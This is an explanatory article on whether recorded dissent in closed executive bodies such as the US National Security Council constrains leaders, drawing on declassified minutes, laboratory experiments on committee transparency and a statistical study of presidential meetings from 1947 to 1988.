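# Recorded dissent in closed executive review bodies and whether it constrains leaders

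## Closed review bodies and what it means to record dissent

A closed review body is a group of officials or executives that examines a decision in private and publishes nothing of its proceedings at the time. Examples include cabinet committees, national security councils and the safety committees inside companies that develop artificial intelligence. In most of these bodies, the members advise and a leader, such as a president, minister, agency head or chief executive, decides after they meet. A member who disagrees can say so in the meeting, and sometimes the objection becomes a recorded dissent, meaning that a lasting record shows who objected and to what.

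People want objections in writing to protect the objector later, to help an inquiry find out who knew what, or to make the leader act differently. The last purpose is separate from the other two because an agency can keep excellent records under a leader who ignores them.

### The National Security Council as an example

The US National Security Council (NSC) has all the features of such a body, and the government has declassified enough of its older papers for researchers to compile data on presidential meetings. Congress created the Council in 1947 to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. Its members do not share in the decision; final authority in the executive branch stays with the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*.

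President Trump set the National Security Council's structure for his second term in a White House memorandum of 20 January 2025, *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). Besides the president and vice president, the members are the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense, energy and the interior, the attorney general, the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the director of the pandemic preparedness office. The director of national intelligence, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, regularly attend without a vote.

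Two committees sit below the Council. In the Principals Committee, cabinet-level officials meet under the national security adviser, who convenes the meeting, sets the agenda and decides who attends. In the Deputies Committee, deputy secretaries meet under the principal deputy national security adviser to prepare issues for their superiors and monitor whether departments carry out the president's decisions.

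The national security adviser is responsible for the Council's own record, and the adviser's principal deputy takes the notes. In the two committees, the Executive Secretary, who heads the NSC staff, must record the conclusions and decisions, what the committee left undecided, and who has to do what next. The Principals Committee's minutes also include its votes, but the Executive Secretary isn't required to record the arguments in either committee.

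A president decides how much of this machinery to use, so the written rules are a poor guide to how often anyone has a chance to object. Eisenhower chaired 329 of the Council's 366 meetings, while Carter convened it formally only ten times in four years, according to the White House's *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997*. Reuters reported in June 2026 that most NSC staff have had no part in key decisions in Trump's second term (*White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, The Straits Times). An unnamed White House official, in KIOS's *All eyes are on Rubio as he navigates the world* (2026), defended the arrangement as "a top-down, not a bottom-up process".

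### Three decision rules

An objection's formal weight depends on the body's decision rule. Where members only advise a leader, it has none, and the leader may adopt a plan however many advisers oppose it. The layout of a committee summary from the Iran hostage crisis, held by the National Security Archive, reflects this rule. The committee saw no alternative to trying to hold down the price of oil. A participant named Duncan agreed, but cautioned that critics would accuse the administration of keeping oil companies from buying adequate supplies. Below his caution are two options for the president, "approve" and "disapprove".

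Under **majority vote**, each member has a share of the decision. On a three-judge appeal panel, two judges can settle a case. The third judge's dissent does not change the judgment, but the outcome would have been different if one of the other two had switched sides, and both know this while they deliberate.

The Principals Committee works by **required agreement**. It can issue policy guidance on its own only if every voting member present either votes for the same option or formally abstains. One formal nonconcurrence sends the issue up to the Council. Members also vote separately on whether the issue needs the president's attention, and a single member who thinks it does can force the referral. A lone objector's power is real but limited to moving the proposal to another meeting, where members once again advise a leader.

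Requiring agreement may also leave less disagreement in the written record. Because one objection holds up everyone, members have a reason to bargain over the wording until nobody objects, and a doubter can abstain without giving a reason. The leader then receives a unanimous paper. Carter saw a similar problem in a department rather than a committee. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his 1980 complaint to his senior foreign policy officials that proposals too often reached him as "the product of consensus" and that the State Department sent him almost no new ideas or criticisms.

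Findings about one rule do not automatically apply to another. A dissenting judge can withhold a vote, but a presidential adviser can usually only argue, rely on their reputation or resign.

### What different records preserve

A later reader's knowledge of an objection depends heavily on the form in which somebody wrote it down.

| Form of record | What a later reader can learn | What stays hidden |
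|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript or tape | Exact words, the order of speaking, who changed position and when | Conversations before the meeting and outside the room |
| Minutes naming speakers | Who objected, and the gist of the reasons in the notetaker's wording | Exact words, and whatever the notetaker thought minor |
| Minutes giving only the outcome | What the body decided or recommended | Who disagreed, and often whether anyone did |
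| Dissenting footnote | Which member rejected which statement in the paper that went to the leader | The debate, and any concessions already made in the main text |
| Signed objection | The objector's own reasons, with a date and an addressee | The replies, and the views of colleagues who did not sign |

One meeting from July 1977 survives in two of these forms. Carter's Policy Review Committee, chaired by Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, discussed how NATO should meet a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions and Minutes of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* contains a summary of the outcome and minutes that name each speaker. The summary also names a few people, so it is a mixed form. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, proposed that NATO give ground and then fight the Soviets to a stalemate. He reasoned that the political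 consequences of such a war would help deter Moscow from starting one.

The summary records only one person disagreeing with Brzezinski. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought that steady growth in defence spending could move NATO towards holding its territory. In the minutes, he also raises a more basic objection. He did not see how a stalemate would deter the Soviets, who could simply keep the land they had taken, and he told Brzezinski that "the restraint will act on us, not them." Robert Bowie of the CIA could not see it either, since the strategy assumed a weaker defender. Harold Brown conceded that all the arguments assumed the defence has an advantage, which Bowie had challenged. The summary omits all of this and shows no one disputing Brzezinski's claim about deterrence, so a president who read only the summary would have thought the dispute was about money.

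Even the minutes have gaps, because the government still withholds several remarks by Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* reports that a summary of another Policy Review Committee meeting was found but no minutes, so nobody can now tell whether anyone there raised a doubt like Bowie's.

Other meetings left no record. Carter had breakfast every Friday with his vice president, his secretaries of state and defense, and Brzezinski, without an agenda or formal notes. The participants sometimes left with different ideas of what they had decided, and the White House history blames this habit for the embarrassing retraction of a UN vote on Israel and Jerusalem. The men who attended Lyndon Johnson's Tuesday lunches, however, praised the meetings' "extraordinary candor", which their subordinates attributed to secrecy and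 informality. Fuller minutes may therefore make discussion more guarded.

A good record also does not prove that the objection affected the person it was meant for. Brzezinski once sent Carter both the detailed minutes and the summary of a meeting on the 1981 defence budget. Carter wrote "Noted only" on the covering memorandum, according to a source note in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

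### Constraint, influence and a test

A leader's preferred policy is the one the leader demonstrably favoured before the objection. **Constraint** is a change to that policy, a condition on it, a delay or its abandonment that would not have happened without the objection. **Influence** is the broader term for any effect of advice on a decision, even when the leader had no settled preference and the advisers supplied one. An adviser who persuades an undecided president therefore has influence but does not constrain the president. People who want recorded dissent as a safeguard usually have a determined leader in mind, so they need evidence of constraint, not just influence. An **override** occurs when the leader goes ahead despite a recorded dissent.

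The minutes of a review meeting can be a poor guide to whether dissent constrained a leader. Suppose a transport minister wants to open a rebuilt road tunnel on 1 May. At the review meeting, the chief engineer objects that nobody has tested the ventilation at full load, and the secretary minutes the objection under her name. The minister opens the tunnel on 1 May anyway. Now suppose the engineer had instead spoken to him privately the day before the meeting. He arrives proposing 1 June, with a full-load test before then, everybody agrees, and the minutes read "opening on 1 June approved". The engineer has delayed the opening by a month, but the minutes don't show that she had any influence.

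To establish constraint, then, an investigator has to answer four questions:

1. What did the leader want beforehand?
2. What did the objector object to?
3. What changed afterwards?
4. What else could explain the change?

The fourth question is usually the hardest. If the contractor had already warned the minister that the traffic signals would not be ready until late May, the delay would have happened without the engineer's warning. In that case she did not constrain him, even if she was right about the ventilation and everyone remembers what she said.

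The July 1977 meeting is a small example of how dissent may constrain a leader. Near the end, Harold Brown said he thought the study could go to the president in its present form. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, asked for better cost figures, and Edward Jayne of the budget office warned that if Brown did not narrow the range of forces, the president would do it for him. Brown replied, "We will work on it." The objections plausibly changed his plan, but this is unproven, because he had admitted earlier in the meeting that the report's cost figures were not good enough and may have meant to improve them anyway. Someone reading only the summary could not tell that his plan might have changed, because it includes his promise of further work but omits the plan he had announced a moment before.

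### Why the test is hard to apply

Leaders drop plans that they expect their advisers to oppose. A president who knows that the Joint Chiefs will fight a troop withdrawal may never propose one. No meeting takes place and nobody objects, so what may be the strongest constraint leaves no record. The recorded cases are weighted towards those in which the leader cared enough to face the opposition, and they will tend to make overrides look more common than they would be if leaders proposed everything they wanted.

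Advisers also act on what they anticipate, with less predictable results. Some object only when they think they can win, which makes dissent look powerful, while others say nothing because they are afraid. Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*, an account of a CNN investigation published in June 2026, quotes a former official on the "fear of bringing bad news to the president". The White House rejected the investigation's claims.

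Leaders also choose who attends, directly or through the national security adviser. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that Brzezinski opened a later meeting in the same 1977 review by relaying the president's rules, one of which limited attendance. According to the CNN investigation, the administration kept military planners out of the discussions before the war with Iran. Several participants accused Johnson of convening the Council in 1965 to "rubber stamp" decisions on Vietnam that he had already made. Leaders can also have reasons other than avoiding criticism for limiting attendance. Johnson worried about leaks, and Truman cut down his Council after it had grown too large for free discussion. Some leaders want to hear dissent. Gerald Ford, by the Ford Library's account, asked for a system in which staff would identify dissents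 and discuss them instead of burying them. Whatever the motive, limiting attendance creates the same difficulty for the test, because a unanimous meeting may mean that the plan was sound or that the person who would have objected was not invited.

Control over attendance matters less if the people who come cannot speak freely. Henry Kissinger became secretary of state in 1973 while remaining national security adviser, and later admitted that the combination did not work. When he chaired a meeting, the State Department's representatives were his subordinates and had to argue his position. Marco Rubio has held both posts since 2025, at first as acting adviser. Curtis (2026), in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*, reported his formal appointment as adviser in September 2026.

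The leader's own staff often write the record. In November 1978, an NSC staff member drafted the National Security Council's *Summary of Conclusions* (1978) for a meeting that Brzezinski had chaired, then asked him to approve it. Under Trump's 2025 memorandum, a voting member who thinks the Principals Committee's minutes are wrong has three business days to complain in writing to the Executive Secretary and the national security adviser, who is normally also the chair. If they cannot settle the complaint, the member may appeal to the White House chief of staff or a designated deputy, whose ruling is final, so the dispute is decided entirely within the White House.

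None of this makes such records false. The memorandum obliges the staff to represent the principals' differences to the president "with accuracy and fidelity", and most observers credited McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, with doing so scrupulously even when he disagreed. But an investigator cannot assume that every adviser was as scrupulous, and does better to look for something the objector wrote or did independently of the notetaker. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, left such evidence when he resigned after the failed mission to rescue the hostages in Iran, which Carter had ordered over his objections.

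## Models and laboratory experiments on dissent under a leader

Minutes rarely record what a leader wanted before anyone objected. Theorists and experimenters avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the leader stands to gain, what each adviser knows and who will see the record. Their studies are less realistic, however, because many of the decision-makers are hypothetical agents in a model or students paid a few francs.

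An objection can constrain a leader in two ways. It can change what the leader believes, for instance by showing that the plan is more dangerous than it looked. It can also make going ahead more damaging for the leader, without changing their opinion of the plan, because an ally withdraws support or an inquiry later finds that the leader was warned. Writing the objection down matters much more in the second case. A spoken warning can convey the same facts as a memorandum, but outsiders will find it hard to hold a leader to a warning that left no record.

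### Objections as information

Government departments disagree constantly, and executives often centralise decisions to keep these disputes from reaching them. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George argued that executives should use the disputes instead. Under what he called **multiple advocacy**, the executive would make sure that somebody argues for each serious option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they harm the choice.

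George's scheme differs from simply letting everyone speak because it also takes account of officials' resources, such as access to the president, a part in carrying out the decision, and allies in Congress or the press. A department that is strong in these can win an argument even when its case is weaker. George quotes the defence analyst Henry Rowen's observation that the officials with the most bargaining power do not necessarily have the best information.

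George also knew that officials can stage a debate by surrounding their favourite option with "straw man" alternatives that no one would choose. They can also make dissent harmless. George cites James Thomson's account of how Vietnam policymakers "domesticated" their devil's advocates, whose recognised role was to argue against the policy. A leader who has listened to a devil's advocate can feel that he has considered the other side, and then do what he had already planned.

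George drew his evidence from a special class of foreign policy decisions and admitted he would have liked a broader base. In one of his cases, the 1954 debate over American intervention in Indochina, he judged the advocacy unusually vigorous but thought no participant had an adequate analysis to argue from. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, was preparing a detailed study against intervention. He seems to have submitted it only after Eisenhower had decided not to intervene, though George suspected it had some effect that people knew about Ridgway's opposition and the coming study.

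Thirty years later, George and Eric Stern reviewed the research since then in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, although George had devised the model and so was not an independent reviewer. They also found that leaders had applied the model unevenly, which made it difficult to evaluate.

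### Laboratory tests of the information route

Psychologists have tested a narrower claim, that disagreement helps a group use what its members already know. They often use a task called a hidden profile, in which each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. Each member's own set of facts points to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know.

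Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, gave such a task to 135 groups of three, who had to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did significantly better, even if no member favoured the right candidate, and better still if one did. The researchers attributed the improvement mainly to more intense discussion. A dissenter can therefore help a group without being right, because people who have to defend a preference share facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

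*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies and found that groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full set. This is clear evidence that groups do worse when information is scattered, but the comparison doesn't test whether a dissenter helps.

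If genuine disagreement is scarce, a leader might assign someone to disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, compared people who really held a minority view with people who argued one because the experimenters had asked them to. The authentic dissenters stimulated more original thinking in their groups than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three and measured whether each group mainly sought information that supported the option it already liked. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The second experiment did not exactly replicate the first, but the finding is more credible because similar results came from different laboratories,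 participants and outcomes. It also fits what Thomson saw in the Johnson administration.

In these experiments the group reached its own view, whereas in most closed review bodies one person decides. George had already pointed out this gap in a 1965 study by Joseph Bower, which simulated 58 investment committees of three Harvard business students each and had them decide by unanimity or by majority. Bower had left out the rule George considered most relevant to government, under which a chief executive decides after the group has argued. George thought a leader might get the benefit of hard argument while avoiding deadlock.

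Half a century later, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, compared hierarchical groups with horizontal ones, and both with individuals. In three large experiments they examined habits of mind that can make conflict more likely:

- **Reactive devaluation** is the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it.
- **Intentionality bias** is the tendency to assume that someone who caused harm meant to cause it.
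- **Risk-seeking over losses** is the tendency to gamble in order to avoid a certain loss.

Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did, and neither structure reduced them significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in dissension.

Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges "the idea of groups as a panacea for improving decision-making". Joshua Kertzer added that group deliberation was unlikely to make Vladimir Putin less willing to take military risks after setbacks in Ukraine, though this extrapolates a long way from an experiment to one autocrat and his advisers.

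The two sets of findings are compatible. In a hidden profile, at least one member has the missing fact, and disagreement brings it out. A bias that everyone shares is harder to correct through discussion, because no member has a reason to object. On this reading, the information route works best when the objector knows something the leader doesn't, and poorly when the whole body shares the same bias. None of these researchers varied whether objections went into a lasting record, so their results cover the effects of dissent but not of recording it.

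### Objections as a cost

An objection can also influence a leader who doesn't believe it. *War and the Inner Circle* (Saunders 2015) starts from the fact that most voters know little about foreign policy and take their cues from elites who seem to know more, chiefly legislators, senior officials and military leaders. A president who keeps these elites supportive, or at least quiet, can usually manage public opinion.

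Elites can hurt a president directly. Legislators can block a bill, hold up a nomination or open an investigation. Officials who dislike a policy can carry it out slowly, and military officers can tell Congress that a war is going badly. Elites can also hurt a president indirectly, when an open quarrel acts as a "fire alarm" for voters who had not been paying attention. Often the prospect of such trouble is enough to constrain a president. Saunders expects the most damaging criticism to come from the president's own party or administration, or from top officers, especially those seen as close to the president.

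Only some of the president's possible responses to opposition count as constraint. Changing the strategy to satisfy the objector does. The president can instead call in favours, give way on an unrelated matter or bring a likely critic into the administration, as Kennedy and Johnson both did with the Republican Henry Cabot Lodge. The president then gives something up, but the policy goes ahead unaltered. The president can also keep damaging information away from people who could use it, and a recorded dissent kept in a locked file is little more of a threat than no dissent at all.

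The political pressure that can restrain a reckless leader does not always favour caution either. Elites are often more hawkish than the public, and legislators who want a war can hold up a bill as easily as those who oppose one. A president who would rather stay out may escalate to keep their support, even if that means adopting a reckless adviser's plan.

Saunders's main evidence in the article is a case study of Johnson and Vietnam, and she says that she does not directly test whether elites matter more than voters. *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War* (Saunders 2018) combines a survey experiment with a case study to explore how leaders accommodate advisers to shape which opinions reach the public. A survey can measure how people react when an adviser opposes a war, but not what a president would give up to keep that adviser quiet. Saunders's broader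 conclusion is that the primary constraints on decisions about war and peace come from elites and not from the public, according to a 2024 announcement by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute of a talk on her book *The Insiders' Game*.

Her argument does not depend on written records, but it suggests that a record would let a legislator or journalist confirm what the adviser had opposed and make the disagreement harder for either side to deny.

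### An illustration with numbers

A simple inequality puts the two routes side by side. Suppose a leader goes ahead with a plan if

b > p(h + d·r)

Here b is the benefit of the plan to the leader, p is the chance that it causes harm, and h is what the leader loses if it does. d is the chance that an override becomes known after harm occurs, and r is the added penalty for going ahead despite a recorded dissent. The right-hand side is the leader's expected loss. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, with b set at 10 and h at 60.

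| Situation | p | d | r | Expected loss | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | 0.1 | – | 0 | 6 | Proceed |
| Recorded dissent, disclosure unlikely | 0.1 | 0.05 | 200 | 7 | Proceed |
| Recorded dissent, disclosure as likely as not | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | 16 | Stop |
| Unrecorded objection that convinces the leader the danger is greater | 0.2 | – | 0 | 12 | Stop |
| Recorded dissent about a rare harm, disclosure certain | 0.01 | 1 | 200 | 2.6 | Proceed |

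The second and third rows have the same objection, danger and penalty. They differ only in the chance of disclosure, which decides the outcome. The leader switches at d = 0.2, where the expected loss equals the benefit of 10. Below that point, a more eloquent memorandum makes no difference unless it changes the leader's mind.

In the fourth row, the objector needs no record. If the leader comes to believe that the chance of harm is 0.2, the expected loss of 12 is enough to stop the plan without any penalty. But the leader has to understand the warning and trust the person who gives it. In *No Substitute for Experience*, Saunders (2017) examined the related question of how the balance of foreign policy experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions in war.

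The last row is the relevant one for using recorded dissent to prevent rare disasters. The leader faces the penalty only if the harm happens, so a leader who thinks the chance is one in a hundred gives the penalty a hundredth of its full weight. With these figures, even if disclosure were certain, the penalty would have to exceed 940 to stop the plan. The leader's own loss, h, may also be far smaller than the loss to everyone else.

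Some of the costs that Saunders describes can arise even if the plan never goes wrong. For example, a senator who learns of the objection can hold up a bill the next week. If the penalty follows from disclosure alone, the condition for going ahead becomes b > p·h + d·r. With a chance of harm of 0.1 and a chance of disclosure of only 0.05, the expected loss is 6 + 10 = 16, and the leader stops. The risk of immediate political trouble can therefore deter a leader much more than the risk of later blame.

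The leader can also lower d, the chance of disclosure, instead of changing the plan. If restricting the circulation of the minutes lowers d from 0.5 to 0.05, the expected loss in the original inequality falls from 16 to 7, and the leader will again go ahead with the plan. A procedure that lets the leader control who sees the record therefore gives the leader an easy way to escape its constraint.

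The inequality assumes a leader who weighs gains and losses evenly. Experiments by Kertzer and his colleagues suggest that this assumption is optimistic when the alternative to a gamble is a certain loss. A president who is already losing a war might go ahead with a gamble even when the inequality implies stopping.

### What it costs to object

So far the adviser has risked nothing by objecting, but in practice advisers risk their access, their influence on other questions and sometimes their jobs. George cites Townsend Hoopes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, who reported that Vice President Hubert Humphrey tried in February 1965 to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam. The White House received Humphrey's views coldly and kept him out of its inner councils for some months.

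The same deterrent can keep an issue from reaching the leader. George cites an example from I. M. Destler, a scholar of foreign policy organisation. Only the Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. But the question never reached the president, because neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense would risk a bureaucratic fight by recommending a change. Destler partly credited Nixon's later renunciation of the weapons to a system of study memorandums, which the White House used to order departments to review a subject. Setting out options when ordered to is less risky for an official than starting a fight.

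The illustration can include this as a second inequality. Let a be the chance that objecting changes the decision, v the value the adviser places on that change, and c the loss the adviser suffers by objecting. An adviser who cares only about the decision objects if a·v > c. If v is 30 and c is 3, the adviser needs more than a one-in-ten chance of success to object. In the table's second row, where disclosure is unlikely, an adviser who cannot change the leader's mind has no chance of changing the decision, so even a small loss keeps the adviser silent.

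Raising the chance of disclosure makes an objection more effective, but it may also increase the penalty the adviser faces for making it. A leader who tolerates private criticism may treat a written objection as preparation for a leak. If that raises the penalty, c, from 3 to 40, the adviser stays silent even when the objection would certainly stop the plan.

Advisers may also object to protect themselves. Someone who expects an inquiry has a reason to record a doubt even if they have no hope of changing the decision. If officials do this routinely, the record will contain more objections, but the leader will have more trouble telling a serious warning from a precaution.

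### Why disclosure can reduce candour

Economists have studied how disclosure affects committees whose members want to look competent. In their models, an outsider judges the members after seeing some or all of what happened in the meeting. The results depend heavily on what members know about their own ability and on whether they can talk before they vote.

Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, modelled committee members who care about making good decisions but also about appearing well informed. Well-informed people tend to agree, so open disagreement suggests to outsiders that at least one member is wrong. The members therefore have a reason to present a united front, whatever they said in private. Caring about their reputation also makes an unconventional decision more attractive, because outsiders will assume that only people with strong information would have made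 it.

*Decision Making in Committees* (Levy, 2007) models members who know how able they are but vote without talking first. When outsiders see only the result, members lean towards whatever the voting rule favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often. Publishing individual votes makes reform more likely, because a member can stand out by voting for it. Greater openness therefore helps some kinds of dissent in Levy's model, whereas members in Visser and Swank's model hide theirs.

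In Fehrler and Hughes (2018), *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, members know their own ability and can also talk to each other. Their working paper, Fehrler and Hughes (2016), sets out the model. Two members choose whether to keep the status quo or change it. Each option is equally likely to be right, and a change requires both votes. With probability q, a member is able and knows the right answer. Otherwise the member gets a weak hint, correct with probability σ. An observer then estimates how likely each member is to be able, and this estimate is the member's entire reward.

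If the observer sees only the group's decision, the members share a reputation and so have an incentive to be honest with each other. A weakly informed member admits it and defers to an able partner, so the pair can err only when neither is able. With q = 0.25 and σ = 0.55, the chance that neither is able is 0.75², or about 0.56. Such a pair chooses wrongly 45 per cent of the time, so the overall error rate is 25.3 per cent.

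If the observer sees everything, nobody admits to being weakly informed. Members also stop changing their minds, because an able member never has a reason to switch, and anyone who says blue and then votes red reveals a lack of ability. Each member votes for the right answer with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.6625, whatever the partner has said. Under the unanimity rule, red needs both votes, so the group errs 56.1 per cent of the time when red is right. When blue is right, the group errs only if both members are wrong, which happens 11.4 per cent of the time. Disclosure therefore favours blue, the status quo, by discouraging members from changing their votes.

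### Fehrler and Hughes's experiment

Fehrler and Hughes tested the model on 132 students in Zurich in May 2013. In each of 20 rounds, two participants were voters and a third was the observer. The computer chose a blue or a red jar at random. A well-informed voter received a ball of the jar's colour, while a less informed voter drew from a jar in which 11 of the 20 balls were that colour. The voters sent each other a message about their colour, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The observer then estimated each voter's chance of being well informed, and each voter's pay rose with their own estimated chance.

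The researchers varied only what the observer could see. In a third version, between secrecy and full visibility, the observer saw how each member voted but not what they said. The table gives the percentage of wrong group decisions, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| What the observer saw | Blue was right | Red was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's decision only | 28.3 (25.3) | 25.8 (25.3) | 27.0 (25.3) |
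| Individual votes as well | 15.5 (25.3) | 46.1 (25.3) | 30.8 (25.3) |
| Votes and discussion | 15.8 (11.4) | 50.7 (56.1) | 33.3 (33.8) |

Compared with secrecy, full visibility roughly doubled the errors when the group should have changed course and nearly halved them when it should not have. Both differences are statistically significant. The overall gap of about six percentage points is less certain, since each of the two averages has a standard error of more than three points. The title's claim that transparency "kills" information sharing is therefore stronger than the overall result supports.

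Voters were less candid in the chats when the observer could read them. When the observer saw only the decision, voters told each other in 91.5 per cent of cases how well informed they were, and they almost never lied. When the observer could read the chats, only 49.5 per cent said anything about how well informed they were. Four in five of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false. When a partner who claimed to be well informed reported the other colour, weakly informed voters always changed their vote under secrecy, but did so a little under half the time under full visibility.

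The participants were still more honest than the model predicts, since in theory nobody should have switched. Fehrler and Hughes suggest that this is because some people dislike lying. Switching to follow a partner who claimed to be well informed also cost only 0.65 francs on average.

Some central banks have published their votes but kept the discussion private. This compromise does no harm in the model, but in the laboratory it produced nearly the same errors as full visibility, apparently because the well-informed voters began to withhold what they knew. A colleague's mistake no longer hurt them and could make them look better by comparison. They lied about their colour in 19.2 per cent of their first messages, and never did so under secrecy.

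When a body that approves dangerous projects must agree unanimously and the status quo is not to go ahead, visibility makes a wrongful approval less likely because one stubborn member can block the project. Fehrler and Hughes show that someone who fears wrongful changes much more than missed ones should prefer visibility under this rule. If a leader decides alone, this protection is lost, because a stubborn adviser cannot block the project and only leaves the leader with worse information.

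Secrecy in the experiment also hid the discussion from the person who controlled the members' rewards, but in a closed review body that person is usually the leader, who is in the room. A presidential adviser in a secret meeting may therefore feel much of the pressure that Fehrler and Hughes's students felt under full visibility. Disclosing the minutes adds a second audience, and an objection that loses the adviser favour with the president may gain the adviser credit with an inspector or a legislature.

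Of the laboratory experimenters, only Fehrler and Hughes varied who could see what members had said, and their groups had no leader who made the decision. Kertzer and his colleagues studied hierarchical groups but tested for biases, not the effect of records. To isolate the effect of recorded dissent, a researcher would have to give a leader a preferred policy, let an adviser object directly to the leader in every group, and vary only whether an outsider with power over the leader could later read the objection.

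## Statistical studies of declassified presidential meetings

Declassified records show presidents making decisions with real consequences, which laboratory experiments cannot show. But researchers using these records can only compare many meetings and adjust for the circumstances they can measure.

The largest study of this kind is *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), by the political scientists Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub. They collected records of 2,685 American foreign policy meetings from 1947 to 1988, under the eight presidents from Truman to Reagan. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council and 1,894 were informal. The informal meetings ranged from a president talking to one adviser to gatherings of dozens of officials.

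### What the collection contains

The team photographed over half a million pages in archives and downloaded the State Department's published series of diplomatic documents, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. They kept a record only if the president took part and no foreign leader did. They divided each record into **speech acts**, each an uninterrupted stretch of one person's words, and got 104,504 speech acts by 1,134 people.

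A transcript is easy to divide into speech acts. For minutes, software split the text wherever a new name or title appeared, and the researchers corrected the result by hand. Data on speech can miss a written objection even when the president responds to it, as a Council meeting of July 1955 shows. The Joint Chiefs had submitted paragraphs adding warnings to a paper on the American position for talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. Eisenhower summed up the warnings as "Trust in the Lord and keep your powder dry" and accepted them on condition that the paper also promised to take notice of any real change in Soviet policy. The appendix reprints a page of these minutes and the speech acts taken from it, which belong to Eisenhower, his secretary of state and his national security adviser. Everyone on this page is discussing the Chiefs' reservations, but the Chiefs have no speech act there because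 they made their case in writing.

The collection is also uneven across administrations. The last column of the table counts the decisions the researchers found that were aimed at adversaries.

| President | Formal meetings held | Formal records obtained | Informal records obtained | Decisions toward adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | 128 | 125 | 90 | 102 |
| Eisenhower | 359 | 337 | 552 | 417 |
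| Kennedy | 89 | 66 | 184 | 124 |
| Johnson | 75 | 72 | 437 | 91 |
| Nixon | 90 | 60 | 393 | 75 |
| Ford | 42 | 34 | 204 | 56 |
| Carter | 41 | 18 | 30 | 22 |
| Reagan | 153 | 79 | 4 | 63 |

Eisenhower's meetings supply 44 per cent of the decisions and Carter's 2 per cent. Records of 186 formal meetings are missing. According to the appendix, these are "overwhelmingly" from the Carter and Reagan years and are missing because declassification is slow. But by its own figures, only 97 of the missing records are from those two presidencies. Another 30 are from Nixon's, a third of his formal meetings, although his papers are older. Some records may therefore be missing because of what the meetings were about, and nobody can say whether the meetings with missing records contained more dissent or less than the others.

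### Estimating hawkishness from biographies

To find out whether the views of the people in the meetings affected what the president decided, the researchers needed a measure of those views that didn't come from the meetings themselves. If they had labelled an adviser a hawk because he argued for bombing, a finding that hawks argue for bombing would have been circular.

The researchers began with 2,119 responses to a 1976 survey of American foreign policy elites. They gave each respondent a hawkishness score by averaging the answers to fifteen questions about the use of force, such as whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the scores from gender, decade of birth, education, party, military and diplomatic service, and combat experience, and applied it to the biographies of all 1,134 speakers. They repeated the procedure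 on 1,000 random resamples of the survey, averaged the results, and adjusted them because Democrats were once the more hawkish party.

The score measures attendees' dispositions rather than the positions they took. The two are correlated, and in a random sample of 425 meetings, people at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend force or other conflict than people at the 20th. But some advisers take positions that their scores would not predict. Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs generally score as more hawkish than secretaries of state, so a general who opposes a war, as Ridgway did in 1954, would probably still raise his group's score.

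### How often people disagreed

The researchers measured dissent separately, in a random sample of 258 meetings spread across the administrations. A research assistant read all 10,682 speech acts in the sample and marked those in which the speaker disagreed with another participant's idea. Some disagreement was explicit, as when Gordon Gray said in January 1958 that he "did not agree" with Treasury data on homeland defence. Often the assistant had to infer it from the surrounding argument, which is why the researchers did not use software for the task.

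By this definition, 15 per cent of advisers' speech acts and 10 per cent of presidents' contained dissent, and 64 per cent of the meetings had some form of debate. Presidents also asked for information or advice in about a third of their speech acts. These figures make it unlikely that the meetings were mostly for show, though some of the questions may have been.

The study's counts of dissent don't show how often anyone opposed the president, because an adviser who disputes a colleague's budget figures counts the same as one who tells the president that his war plan will fail. The definition of dissent also doesn't cover what happened afterward, so the study can't show whether proposals that drew dissent fared differently from those that didn't.

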